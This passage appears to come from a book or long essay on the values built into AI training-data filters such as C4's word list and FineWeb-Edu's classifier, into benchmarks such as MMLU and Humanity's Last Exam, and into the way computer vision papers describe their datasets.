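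Wealthier schools may simply teach journalism better, in which case the filter would be measuring something real. Gururangan and colleagues therefore compared its scores with three other judgments of quality:

- **Factual accuracy.** Articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rated as reliable scored no differently from articles by unreliable outlets.
- **Exam marks.** In 12,100 essays from an English test for non-native speakers, the examiners' marks had only a weak correlation with the filter's scores (r = 0.12). The essay question mattered much more. Essays on whether advertisements make products look better than they are scored nearly 70 points higher than essays on whether it is best to travel in a group.
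- **Literary prizes.** Among Pulitzer Prize winners, poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction and novels. They also scored lower than fan fiction.

The school articles show a similar pattern. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. The filter measured how closely a text resembled news, reference works and published books.

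The filter may still be useful, because it was built to remove junk and a prize-winning play isn't typical web junk. Gururangan and colleagues acknowledge that exams and prizes have their own biases. But they also found that many other language models had relied on the same few sources, and that papers cited Wikipedia as an example of high-quality text without explaining why it was high-quality. ImageNet's makers similarly disclosed using WordNet but didn't state the assumption behind that choice.

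### The word list behind C4

Google's C4, a dataset from the same period, used a cruder test. Its makers took pages that Common Crawl had collected in April 2019 and discarded every page containing any word on a list of "bad" words. The list was originally meant to keep a search engine from suggesting obscene searches, where a mistake does little harm.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the word list. The list had removed 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, presumably because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word. When the researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed pages by topic, only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups concerned medicine, science, law and politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. Of 50 removed pages that contained "lesbian"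 or "gay", the researchers found that 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

The list removed 42% of the pages estimated to be in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

The dialect figures are less certain than they look, because they come from the same dialect model, trained on tweets, that Sap and colleagues used. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American English to read C4 texts that this model had assigned to the dialect. The readers found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the texts, and in only 23% of those the model was most confident about. Many of the texts were lists of search terms and rappers' names. However, tests with a separate program that detects grammatical features,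 such as the missing "is" in "he at home", showed that every dialect feature tested was rarer after the word list was applied. The list probably did remove the dialect disproportionately, but 42% is a rough estimate.

Deas and colleagues also found that the list partly did what its users wanted. In the version of C4 made without the list, readers judged a larger share of the dialect texts inappropriate or stereotyped. The readers also judged that 51% of the texts with dialect features that remained in C4 were probably not written by native speakers, and some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. Keeping more pages would therefore not be enough to represent African American English well.

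### What replaced these filters

Dodge and colleagues advised against using word lists to filter web text, and the makers of some later datasets stopped using them. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a filter that checks a page's web address instead. It uses a list of 4.6 million banned sites and scores addresses by the words in them, giving worse words more weight. RefinedWeb's makers found that common lists of banned sites wrongly included popular blogging platforms. Penedo and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face also filtered by address when they built the FineWeb dataset. They tested several of C4's other rules and kept most of them, such as the one against very short pages.

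Word lists are still useful for comparison with newer filters. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested C4's list, three other filters for harmful text and three guard models for chatbots. Among sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, C4's list flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. Two of the three guard models agreed moderately with the list (κ = 0.50), although companies and universities had trained them on quite different definitions of harm.

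The sample contained only flagged sentences, so these percentages don't show how often a filter would remove a mention of transgender people from the web as a whole. Stranisci and colleagues also report that two linguistics students would have kept 88.5% of the text that filters flagged. But the researchers chose the 500 sentences the students read to include many on which the systems disagreed. The students' judgments were also open to dispute. For example, one argued for keeping an advertisement for call girls because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented.

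Quality filters changed mainly in the examples of good text they used. DCLM, a 2024 dataset, used Reddit posts that explain things simply and a collection of instructions and answers written largely by AI. *MiniCPM4* (2025) describes a mixture that included school materials, textbook-style writing by language models and pages that a language model had rated highly. FineWeb-Edu, which Penedo and colleagues released alongside FineWeb, relied entirely on a language model's ratings instead of reference texts.

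### FineWeb-Edu's educational scores

Penedo and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3 to rate 460,000 web pages for their educational value from primary to grade school. Their instructions told it to add up points:

- One point for some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements.
- A second for covering relevant material, even if the page is superficial, disorganised or not closely aligned with educational standards.
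- A third for a coherent page that is suitable for teaching and introduces key concepts from school curricula.
- A fourth for a clear, consistent page that resembles a textbook chapter and isn't too advanced for grade school.
- A fifth for an outstanding page that reasons in detail, is easy to follow and contains nothing complex or non-educational.

The team chose the school level so that Llama wouldn't favour highly technical pages, such as summaries of research papers.

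Rating every page this way would have cost too much. *LittleLearner* (2026) estimates that even with a cheaper model, rating FineWeb-Edu alone, which is less than a tenth of FineWeb, would cost about $46 million. Penedo and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier on 410,000 of Llama's ratings and used it to score all of FineWeb. They kept pages that scored at least 3, which discarded 91% of the text and reduced the dataset from 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to 1.3 trillion. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a threshold of 2 would have kept 5.4 trillion tokens, about four times as much text.

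On 50,000 pages that it hadn't learned from, the classifier scored 82% on a standard measure of accuracy, measured against Llama's ratings. This shows that it copied Llama fairly well, but not that Llama was right. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had master's students rate 100 pages by the same criteria, with three students rating each page. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of a later version of Llama. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed a lot with style, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller. Checking Llama's ratings with a second language model would help less than it seems, because models often make the same mistakes.

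Other developers adopted the method quickly. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open Swiss model, lists FineWeb-Edu among the model's training data, along with a version of DCLM filtered by the same classifier. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean model, describes a similar scorer, trained on human ratings, that rates text from 0 to 5. The model's developers kept only the top half of the text in one late phase of training and the top 35% in the next.

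*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes applying FineWeb-Edu's instructions to other languages, changing them only by adding a note of the page's language. The instructions mention "school curricula" without specifying a country, so a language model rating a page in another language may well judge it by what American schools teach.

### Whose text the educational filter drops

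Penedo and colleagues published unusually detailed evidence about what their filter changes. They trained two models that differed only in their training data, one on FineWeb and one on FineWeb-Edu, and measured each model's perplexity on many kinds of text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

| Text | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
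| Research papers on arXiv | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Wikipedia: mathematics | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Wikipedia: arts and entertainment | 13.7 | 19.0 |
| Reddit posts | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| An incel forum | 18.3 | 20.8 |
| Tweets in White-aligned English | 98.5 | 192.4 |
| Tweets in African American English | 246.9 | 575.1 |

The educational model was much worse at predicting tweets of both kinds, so most of the loss probably comes from removing informal writing in general. But the gap between dialects also widened, with perplexity on the African American English tweets rising from 2.5 times that on the other tweets before filtering to 3.0 times afterwards. Many people would be glad the model learned less from the incel forum, but the same filter made it worse at predicting encyclopedia articles about entertainment.

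Deas and colleagues found that pages the dialect model assigned to African American English made up about 0.03% of FineWeb and 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, the lowest share in any dataset they examined. They also tested 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality on another collection of web pages, and 13 gave lower scores to African American English than to the English the researchers associate with White Americans. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia among their reference texts, so a formal reference text doesn't always put the dialect at a disadvantage, and each filter needs to be tested separately.

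Style affects the scores even when a page's information stays the same. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model rewrite 100,000 random pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the content. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6% to 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas they examined. Some of this increase is intended, because the scoring instructions reward coherent pages, and a tidier page may be easier to learn from. But someone who knows a subject well and writes about it casually will lose points for style alone.

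A filter can also fail to serve its stated purpose. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) reports that a filter for educational value largely removed preschool and primary-level pages and kept more of the advanced ones.

A high educational score also doesn't guarantee that a page is harmless. Apertus's developers considered FineWeb-Edu's selective instructions sufficient, so they didn't run their toxicity filter on it. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that quality filters leave most toxic text in place. The filters it tested compared pages with reference documents, so the result may not apply to educational scores, but it is a good reason to check whether it does.

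### The defence that filtered text makes better models

Engineers have a strong answer to these criticisms, because filtering improves models' test scores. Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each dataset. Accuracy on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, rose from 33% with FineWeb to 37% with FineWeb-Edu. On ARC, a set of school science questions, it rose from 46% to 57%. FineWeb-Edu also gave MMLU results similar to those from Matrix, another public dataset, with almost ten times less text.

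These results are good evidence that the filter is useful. Only the data differed between the models, and a correct answer about photosynthesis is correct for everyone. Filtered text is a good choice for anyone who wants a small model to know more school science. The results are weaker evidence that the discarded text was worse in general. The filter selects material suited to grade-school teaching, and ARC consists of grade-school science questions, so we would expect a large gain on ARC even if the filter had made the model worse at much else.

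The makers also used benchmarks to choose the filter. They set its threshold at 3 because that gave the best compromise between scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning and scores on other tests. They had selected benchmarks whose scores varied little between training runs, rose steadily during training and were above chance for small models. These are good technical criteria, but none of them concerns whose questions the benchmarks contain. If a filter removes text that no benchmark covers, the scores won't fall, and the team will have no reason to reconsider the filter.

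*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) argues that every method of selecting data has a target, which researchers often set without saying so by adjusting the method until benchmark scores improve. The study made the target explicit by choosing web pages that resembled benchmark questions. Across more than 500 models, this method matched the results of DCLM's filtered data with about half the computation.

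Nait Saada and colleagues went further and used the questions from an easy version of ARC as their reference texts. The resulting model did better on that benchmark than models trained with any other reference set they tried. With most of those other sets, stricter filtering raised the benchmark score but eventually made the model worse at predicting the reference texts. The filter's formula helps explain this, because it gives pages higher scores for being unlike the rest of the web as well as for resembling the reference texts, and the reference texts least like the web were closest to the benchmark.

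They also tested whether a filter's scores measure quality in general. If they do, a model trained on high-scoring text should predict low-scoring text better than a model trained on the low-scoring text itself. This mostly happened when the researchers damaged text by scrambling the words in some documents, but it didn't happen when they ranked text by a filter's score. The test is demanding, because excellent pages about chemistry may not help a model predict gossip. Still, the result supports their conclusion that such filters remove some bad pages but mainly bring the training data closer to what the benchmarks measure.

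Research on types of writing suggests the same thing. *Register Always Matters* (2025) found that training on opinion pieces raised benchmark scores, while replacing some of the opinion, instructions and descriptions with online discussion or transcribed speech lowered them. The lower scores could mean that discussion is a poor source of knowledge, or that the benchmarks don't test what people learn from it, such as how to follow an argument between several speakers.

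Benchmarks can detect some of what filters remove. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) reports that keeping only "universal" content, such as mathematics and formal science, lowers MMLU scores in subjects that depend on local knowledge, including law and regional history. But *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) sorted FineWeb's pages by region and cultural topic and found no benchmark for 21% of the combinations.

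Some evidence suggests that the gains also carry over to new tests. When the study that matched web pages to benchmarks targeted a different set, its models still did at least as well on the original tests as models trained on text from the usual filters. A filter that only improved scores on the benchmarks it targeted would not have produced this result. However, machine learning researchers chose both sets. If they share an idea of what a model should know, as Harding's argument would lead us to suspect, a filter could improve scores on one set after another without the results testing that idea.

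This assumption is harder to see than the one behind GPT-3's filter. FineWeb-Edu's makers published their criteria, and other teams use different recipes, so neither the criteria nor the threshold is a hidden value under the working test. But the teams do choose the best recipe in the same way, by comparing scores on much the same benchmarks. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only on academic benchmarks and that tests closer to how people use language models might be more reliable.

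### An experiment that would break the circle

Researchers would need to change both the filter and the tests to find out whether filtered text is better in general. Nait Saada and colleagues swapped the reference texts but scored their models mainly on one benchmark. The benchmark-matching study changed the target but still used researchers' own tests, and neither study used tasks chosen by people outside the field.

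Researchers could remove only obvious junk from a large pool of web pages, then select three datasets of equal size from the rest. They would select the first with FineWeb-Edu's classifier. For the second, they would use reference texts chosen by a group whose writing the classifier tends to drop, such as speakers of African American English or contributors to rural local newspapers. The third would be a random sample. They would train several identical models on each dataset, because a single run could do well by luck.

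Before anyone trained a model, the same group would write tasks it wanted the model to do, with the answers. A rural group might ask for the main complaint in a long thread about a water supply, or for an explanation of a joke in a local column. A second group, with no say in the reference texts, would write its own tasks. The researchers would test every model on both sets and on the standard benchmarks.

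If the educational filter did best on all the tests, its defenders would have much better evidence than they have now. If each filter did best only on tasks from the people who had shaped it, the scores would mostly reflect a match between data and test. The second group's tasks would help distinguish these possibilities, because neither filter's makers had them in mind. If the random sample did best on those tasks, both filters would have reduced the models' breadth somewhat.

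The tasks would need to be easy, because models of this size fail at anything difficult, and a task that every model fails can't show which data is better. Measuring how well each model predicts the group's own writing would be simpler, but it could reward models for imitating the group's dialect. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English. These users may want a model that understands their dialect without imitating it, so the tasks should test understanding.

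Anyone who can build such a dataset could afford the experiment. Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 models while developing FineWeb, using about 80,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. At that average, training nine models, three for each dataset, would take roughly 10,000 hours. The researchers would also have to pay the two groups for their time and accept the tasks they chose, even if those tasks made a popular filter look worse.

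## Benchmarks that define knowledge and intelligence

Engineers use benchmark scores to choose filters for web text, and companies use them to tell the public how good a model is. A claim that a new model is more knowledgeable or intelligent than the last one usually means that it answered more questions correctly on particular tests, and somebody had to decide that those questions would represent knowledge or intelligence.

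### From a word to a score

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers, publishes an Intelligence Index and explains how it builds it. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company divides intelligence into four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), picks two or three tests for each, and sets a grading rule and a weight for each test. If a model's result on test i is aᵢ and the test's weight is wᵢ, the index is

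I = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

where the weights add up to 1. Each category currently gets 25%.

Suppose model X scores 70 on coding and science and 40 on the other two categories, while model Y scores 55 on all four. With equal weights they tie at 55. If coding counted for 40% and the other categories for 20% each, X would lead by 58 to 55. If the general category counted for 40% instead, Y would lead by 55 to 52. The models' answers are the same in all three cases. More testing couldn't settle which weights are right, because that depends on what people want from a model.

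Artificial Analysis made smaller choices of the same kind. In its test of factual knowledge, correct answers count for 10% of the index and avoiding false ones counts for 5%. Someone choosing a model for a hospital might prefer the reverse. The tests are also mostly in English, and the company reports performance in other languages separately, so a model could become much worse at Hindi without lowering its index score. The company discloses all this and warns that the index may not apply to every use.

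### The comparison with IQ tests

In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) argue that benchmark makers face a problem that psychologists have long had with IQ. "Intelligence" is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. "Open-minded", for example, describes how someone tends to respond to new evidence and also praises them for it. Anyone who defines intelligence has to decide which abilities deserve praise, and people disagree about this both between and within cultures.

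Some psychologists have tried to use statistics to define intelligence without having to decide which abilities matter. People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, and Charles Spearman proposed measuring the hidden factor behind this pattern, which he called g. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that g covers only the most general level of ability. Psychologists still disagree about how to divide up narrower abilities such as memory, and some worry that g itself may vary with the set of tasks. The purpose of a test also influences the definition of intelligence. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon designed the first IQ test in 1905 to pick out schoolchildren with learning difficulties, and a test meant to detect dementia would need different tasks.

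Benchmark makers make the same kind of choice when they select tasks. SuperGLUE, a 2019 benchmark, averages eight language tasks into a score for progress towards "general-purpose language understanding". HELM, a later benchmark, includes detecting toxic language, which SuperGLUE leaves out. Neither set of tasks follows from the meaning of "language". In computer vision, researchers made object recognition the standard task, although people use their eyes for much else. That choice is partly why the field has needed so many lists of labels.

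Values also affect how researchers show that a test measures something real. Defenders of IQ point out that scores predict health, education and success at work. They chose those outcomes because people care about them. Machine learning researchers often test a model on examples held back from the dataset used to train it, which shows only that it can handle more of the same material. To show that a score predicts something else, they have to decide what it should predict.

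Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li's third concern is that a test can help cause the outcomes it predicts. If a school gives fewer resources to pupils with low IQ scores, those pupils may do worse later, and the test will look like a good predictor. In machine learning, seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, involved matching sequences of text. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li suggest that this may have helped transformers, the type of network behind most language models, attract money and attention that other types didn't get. This is the most speculative part of their argument. Transformers have since succeeded at so many other tasks that GLUE probably explains little of their lead, though nobody knows what another type of network would have achieved with the same investment.

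Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li define ethical values very broadly, as considerations about what is more or less worth doing. By that definition, choosing a task almost automatically involves values. A sceptic could accept this but add that choosing a topic doesn't bias what researchers find out about it. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li partly agree, writing that once researchers have settled the tasks and standards, only epistemic values should decide the results. Their objection applies best to the name given to a score. A researcher who reports results on eight tasks as "language understanding" has added a judgment about which tasks matter, and readers may mistake that judgment for part of the measurement.

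The paper recommends that benchmark makers write down the values behind their choice of tasks and their standards of validity. It also recommends that conferences give ethics reviewers guidance on these choices and publicise papers that handle them well, and that funders avoid concentrating on methods that are already popular. Its example of good practice is HELM, whose makers started from uses of language models that matter to society, reported several measures and listed what was missing. The paper also draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's proposal that research on intelligence should find out what would let members of every group develop their potential, and what stops them. This is close to Harding's advice about where research should start. The paper has no evidence that documenting values changes what researchers build, and it acknowledges that little is known about the effects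 of ethics review.

### MMLU and questions that need local knowledge

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced MMLU in 2020 to measure what language models had learned. Students collected multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from free online sources, including practice questions for exams. Several subjects are American, such as US history and US foreign policy. In another subject, a model must identify actions that are clearly wrong "according to ordinary moral standards in the US as of 2020". Haraway might have approved of this wording, because it states whose standards apply. But engineers lose that information when they combine these answers with the ones on physics into a single score.

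Developers later translated MMLU to test models in other languages. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) investigated what the translated questions tested. Annotators read 50 questions from each subject, 2,850 in all, and marked whether answering required knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect. Questions that required any of these counted as culturally sensitive, and the rest as culturally agnostic.

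The annotators marked 28% of the questions as culturally sensitive. Of those that required geographic knowledge, 84.9% were about North America or Europe. A student in Lagos who took the test in Yoruba would still face questions about American history. These questions test real knowledge, so they aren't mistakes, but it is misleading to treat the score as a measure of how well a model serves Yoruba speakers.

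Singh and colleagues also found that model rankings changed more when only the culturally sensitive questions were counted than when only the agnostic ones were. This result is harder to interpret, partly because the agnostic questions make up 72% of the sample, so a ranking based on them will resemble the overall ranking whatever they are about. Chance also affects scores more in the smaller, culturally sensitive group, where a score of 80% on about 800 questions has a margin of error of 2.8 points, compared with 1.7 points on about 2,050 agnostic questions. And because mathematics questions rarely need cultural knowledge, a model that is strong in mathematics may do relatively better on the agnostic questions for that reason alone. Drawing many random sets of 800 questions with the same mix of subjects as the culturally sensitive set would show how much rankings change by chance.

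The label "culturally agnostic" is also somewhat doubtful, because it means that the annotators didn't notice any cultural knowledge in the question, and people are least likely to notice the knowledge they all have. A question about how a typical family divides its income might look universal to annotators who all grew up in similar families. The 28% figure may therefore understate how many questions require cultural knowledge.

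*Global MMLU* offers the questions in 42 languages with the annotators' labels attached, so researchers can report results for the two kinds of question separately. It can show that MMLU has few questions about Nigeria, but translating and labelling the existing questions doesn't add new ones. Artificial Analysis uses a shorter version, with about 400 questions in each of 16 languages, for its separate multilingual index.

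### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

By 2025 the leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, so it was no longer useful for distinguishing between them. Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built a much harder test, *Humanity’s Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Nearly 1,000 contributors from 50 countries, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees, wrote its 2,500 public questions. One requires translating an inscription in Palmyrene, an ancient script, and another requires stating how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird supports.

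The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, describe how a question got in:

1. A contributor wrote an original question in English with a short, unambiguous answer that a search engine wouldn't quickly find, and explained the solution.
2. Several leading models tried it. The question went forward only if they failed or, for multiple-choice questions, did worse on average than random guessing.
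3. Between one and three reviewers with graduate degrees in the field suggested improvements.
4. Organisers and expert reviewers approved the final selection.

Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to write questions that the models would get wrong, and about 13,000 succeeded. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author.

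The rules prohibit open-ended questions and subjective interpretation. A historian could ask for the date of a treaty but not which of two explanations of a war is more convincing. A lawyer could ask what a statute says but not whether a client should settle. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, while the humanities and social sciences together make up 9%. The makers say they emphasised mathematics because it tests reasoning useful in many fields. The rules probably contributed to the imbalance too, since very hard questions with short answers are easier to write in mathematics than in history.

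The second step also tied the exam to the weaknesses of particular models. The exam was therefore much less likely to include knowledge that the models of 2024 already had, however important that knowledge was. A commentary from the University of Sydney (2026) describes the questions as probing the limits of current AI. The makers acknowledge that the first scores were low partly by design. OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0%, which was a poor measure of its overall academic knowledge.

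Models have since improved a lot. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 25.3%, and Artificial Analysis has recorded a score of 55.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the 2,158 questions without images. Models can now answer many of the questions that were recently too hard for them, which is good evidence of progress on questions of this kind.

### Wrong answers in chemistry and biology

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, found some of the exam's answers puzzling and checked them against published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29% of the answers in those subjects were incorrect or misleading, and that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and were not required to check it fully. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer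 was oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of this artificial element, each lasting about a millisecond, and chemists doubt that it would behave like a noble gas.

The rule that models had to fail each question helps explain how so many bad answers got in, because models fail when the official answer is wrong as well as when the question is too hard. Suppose that 5% of the 70,000 attempts, or 3,500, had a wrong official answer, and that models almost never gave the same wrong answer. Nearly all 3,500 would survive among the 13,000 questions that went to reviewers, raising the error rate from 5% to about 27%. The reviewers would then have a few minutes per question to find the errors. As with annotator C in the earlier example, the models' answers in these cases were evidence of a mistake, but the procedure counted them as failures.

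The exam's makers arranged their own review of questions in biology, chemistry and health. Experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, or 25% under rules closer to FutureHouse's. Chemistry, biology and medicine make up 18% of the exam, so even an error rate of 29% in those subjects would affect only about 5% of all questions.

Other subjects had problems too. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the exam question by question and accepted only 668 of the 2,500 without revision. A question could need revision because its wording was unclear or its solution was faulty, even if its answer was right. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops models tested on the exam, but anyone can check their corrections.

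The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have since released HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions that they cleaned and refined with help from research communities. Half test reasoning and half test knowledge. Artificial Analysis, which gives models no tools on HLE-Diamond, warns that the scores aren't directly comparable with its results on the original exam, because HLE-Diamond is a refined subset and 272 of its questions include an image.

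### Three different faults

A medical benchmark can have wrong answers, narrow coverage or a questionable idea of what it measures, and any of these can occur without the others, though critics often treat them as the same complaint. Its answer key might give an unsafe dose of a drug. Its questions might leave out malaria. Or each question might list a patient's symptoms and ask for the disease, although much of a doctor's skill lies in working out what to ask the patient. Fixing one of these problems doesn't fix the others. For example, adding malaria questions in the same format wouldn't test whether a model knows what to ask.

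Researchers can find wrong answers by ordinary checking. FutureHouse only had to understand chemistry and have enough time to question the answer about oganesson; it didn't need an unusual view of knowledge. It also helped that FutureHouse came from outside the project and had no prize or co-authorship at stake. The exam's makers accepted that the published evidence mattered, so they could correct mistakes without first agreeing with their critics about what knowledge is.

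Ordinary checking can also find narrow coverage, if someone compares the questions with a list of what the benchmark should cover. *Global MMLU* did this for regions and cultures. However, the check can miss anything the list leaves out. A reviewer who counts questions by country will notice if Nigeria is missing, but may not notice that every question comes from a university syllabus.

Correcting a benchmark's answers and balancing the sources of its questions can leave a contestable idea of knowledge in place. If Humanity's Last Exam had no wrong answers and an equal number of questions from every country and academic field, reviewers could agree on every answer and still disagree about whether knowledge consists of giving short answers to hard academic questions. HLE-Diamond is a better exam than the original, but it keeps the same idea of knowledge. Its equal split between reasoning and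 knowledge is another decision about what the score means.

### The makers' reply

Humanity's Last Exam has a good defense against the charge that it hides a definition of intelligence. It publishes its rules, and it tests a narrow target because that target can be measured reliably. Each question has one short answer, so a grader only has to decide whether a response matches it. Open-ended questions require a person or a model to judge quality, and the judges may share a blind spot.

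The consortium also writes that a high score on the exam would show expert-level performance on closed-ended academic questions, but not, by itself, that a model can do independent research or has general intelligence. It hopes the exam will speed up the move to more open-ended tests. The 2026 paper has a plainer title than the original and uses the abbreviation HLE throughout.

Under the working test, the rule of one checkable answer is not a hidden value, because the makers stated it and gave reasons. How people use the score is still open to criticism. The name "Humanity's Last Exam", which is still in use, suggests something much larger than closed-ended academic questions. Artificial Analysis gives HLE-Diamond 10% of an index that it calls "Intelligence", and readers who see only the index won't see the consortium's stated limits on what the exam shows. A more modest name would probably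 help more than Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li's advice to document values, which would do little here because the documentation already exists.

### What could expose a contestable definition

Researchers can question a definition by building a test on a different one. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) argue that hard tests measure the best a model can do and miss its failures on easy tasks. They wrote 544 simple prompts in related groups of four. In one prompt, the model has to count the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The top five models got between 96% and 98% of single attempts right, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a group of four.

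Arithmetic accounts for most of this drop. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four prompts in a row right 88.5% of the time. The models were equally capable in both calculations, but Kelly and colleagues had changed the standard from usually right to reliably right. Someone who wants a model to handle invoices unsupervised may well prefer their version.

Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, show that insiders can question the field's usual idea of ability. They probably had a strong incentive to do so, because customers notice when a model fails at something as simple as counting mugs. But their test also rests on assumptions. They chose tasks that people find easy and where a failure would be surprising. Most of the models' mistakes were in visual perception. One task is to name the colours of letters in a neon sign, which a colour-blind person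 might not find easy.

Researchers could also compare scores with results outside the test, such as whether models with higher exam scores give doctors more useful advice. This would test the exam itself, but researchers would still choose the outcome, and people in the same field may choose similar ones. OpenAI's GDPval, for example, tests models on tasks from 44 occupations in major sectors of the US economy. Artificial Analysis still runs a version of it, though no longer as part of the index. The index's current knowledge-work tests include business projects and tasks in finance, marketing and sales.

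These tests are much closer to ordinary work than an inscription in Palmyrene, and GDPval's name openly refers to economic output. But GDP leaves out unpaid care at home, the kind of work that Dorothy Smith said people in ruling groups fail to see as work. A benchmark maker who followed Harding would ask people who do this work what they need to know. Someone looking after a parent with dementia might want a model to notice that a new medicine could explain a week of worse confusion, or to judge whether a change at night can wait until morning. Doctors could check many of the answers, so the benchmark could keep strict grading while testing knowledge that the usual tests leave out.

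## Reading research papers for the values of a field

A team that builds a rival benchmark can question one definition of knowledge at a time, but researchers can learn what a whole field values by reading its published papers. Authors write papers to persuade reviewers from their own community, so they tend to praise whatever they expect those reviewers to value and leave out what they think nobody will miss.

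### How content analysis works

Content analysis is a social science method for turning a large set of documents into data. Analysts choose the documents, write a codebook that defines what to look for, then read each document and record what they find. Some entries are simple facts, such as whether a paper reports its annotators' pay, while others need judgment, such as whether a sentence praises a method for being new. Analysts can fix the codebook in advance or add to it when a theme keeps turning up. They then count the entries and interpret the pattern.

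### What papers on vision datasets leave out

In *Do Datasets Have Politics?*, Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna (2021) used this method to study how computer vision researchers describe their datasets. They found 487 datasets by sampling papers from a collection of 50,694, noting the datasets those papers used, and following references to other datasets. They analysed the 13 with more than 4,000 citations and 100 others, keeping the same proportions of faces, bodies and other subjects as in the full list. ImageNet had more than one major paper, so the 113 datasets had 114 publications, dated from 1994 to 2020.

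The codebook had 95 variables, which followed a dataset from its makers' motives to its storage. The researchers also picked out statements in which makers called something good or important, and sorted these into themes. They concluded that the field favours four values and neglects four others:

| Favoured | Neglected | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Care | Makers praised fast, cheap labelling. Of 63 publications that used human annotators, 4 mentioned pay. Of 100 datasets with human subjects, 5 came with any mention of ethics review and 5 with any mention of privacy. |
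| Universality | Contextuality | Makers called their data diverse, realistic or complete, but rarely discussed where in the world the pictures came from. |
| Impartiality | Positionality | Makers described their checks on human bias. Of the 63 publications with annotators, 40 said who they were and 5 gave demographic details. Makers didn't describe their own position. |
| Model work | Data work | Of 114 publications, 97 presented a new algorithm. Only 3 datasets had a permanent identifier, and 23 of the 69 web addresses printed in papers no longer worked. |

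The article gives no overall figure for consent, but some of its cases show how dataset makers approached it. The makers of one biometric collection complained that recruits had become reluctant to give fingerprints. Another team couldn't persuade people to share photographs from before and after plastic surgery, so it took such photographs from the web. The makers of CAFE, a set of children's facial expressions, obtained the parents' consent and went through ethics review. Makers also gave few reasons for their categories. They might describe a dataset as diverse in age or ethnicity without explaining why they chose those characteristics.

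The preference for impartiality over positionality bears most directly on claims of neutrality. PASCAL VOC describes its web photographs as very "unbiased" because no vision researcher had taken or selected them. VAIS, a dataset of ship pictures, takes the opposite view of web photographs and uses images its own team collected, because people tend to upload attractive ones. Comparing the two datasets would reveal this disagreement but not the idea they share, that bias enters through particular people and a good procedure can remove it.

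This idea nearly meets the working test for a shared assumption, but reading papers can't show that a different approach would have changed the data. To show that, Scheuerman and colleagues rely on other research, including a study in which annotators who knew about gang activity labelled tweets very differently from those who didn't.

It is also harder to show that a field neglects a value than that it favours one. A team can pay its annotators well and not mention it. Every paper leaves out most details, so an omission is informative only if readers had reason to expect the information. Scheuerman and colleagues based their expectations largely on earlier criticism of machine-learning data and on social computing, which studies how people use technology together. They acknowledge that vision researchers might describe their own values differently, and consider their different perspective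 a strength. It probably helped them notice what insiders omit. But all three worked at Google at the time, and annotators might have looked for other information, such as how often a client rejected finished work without paying for it.

### What influential papers praise

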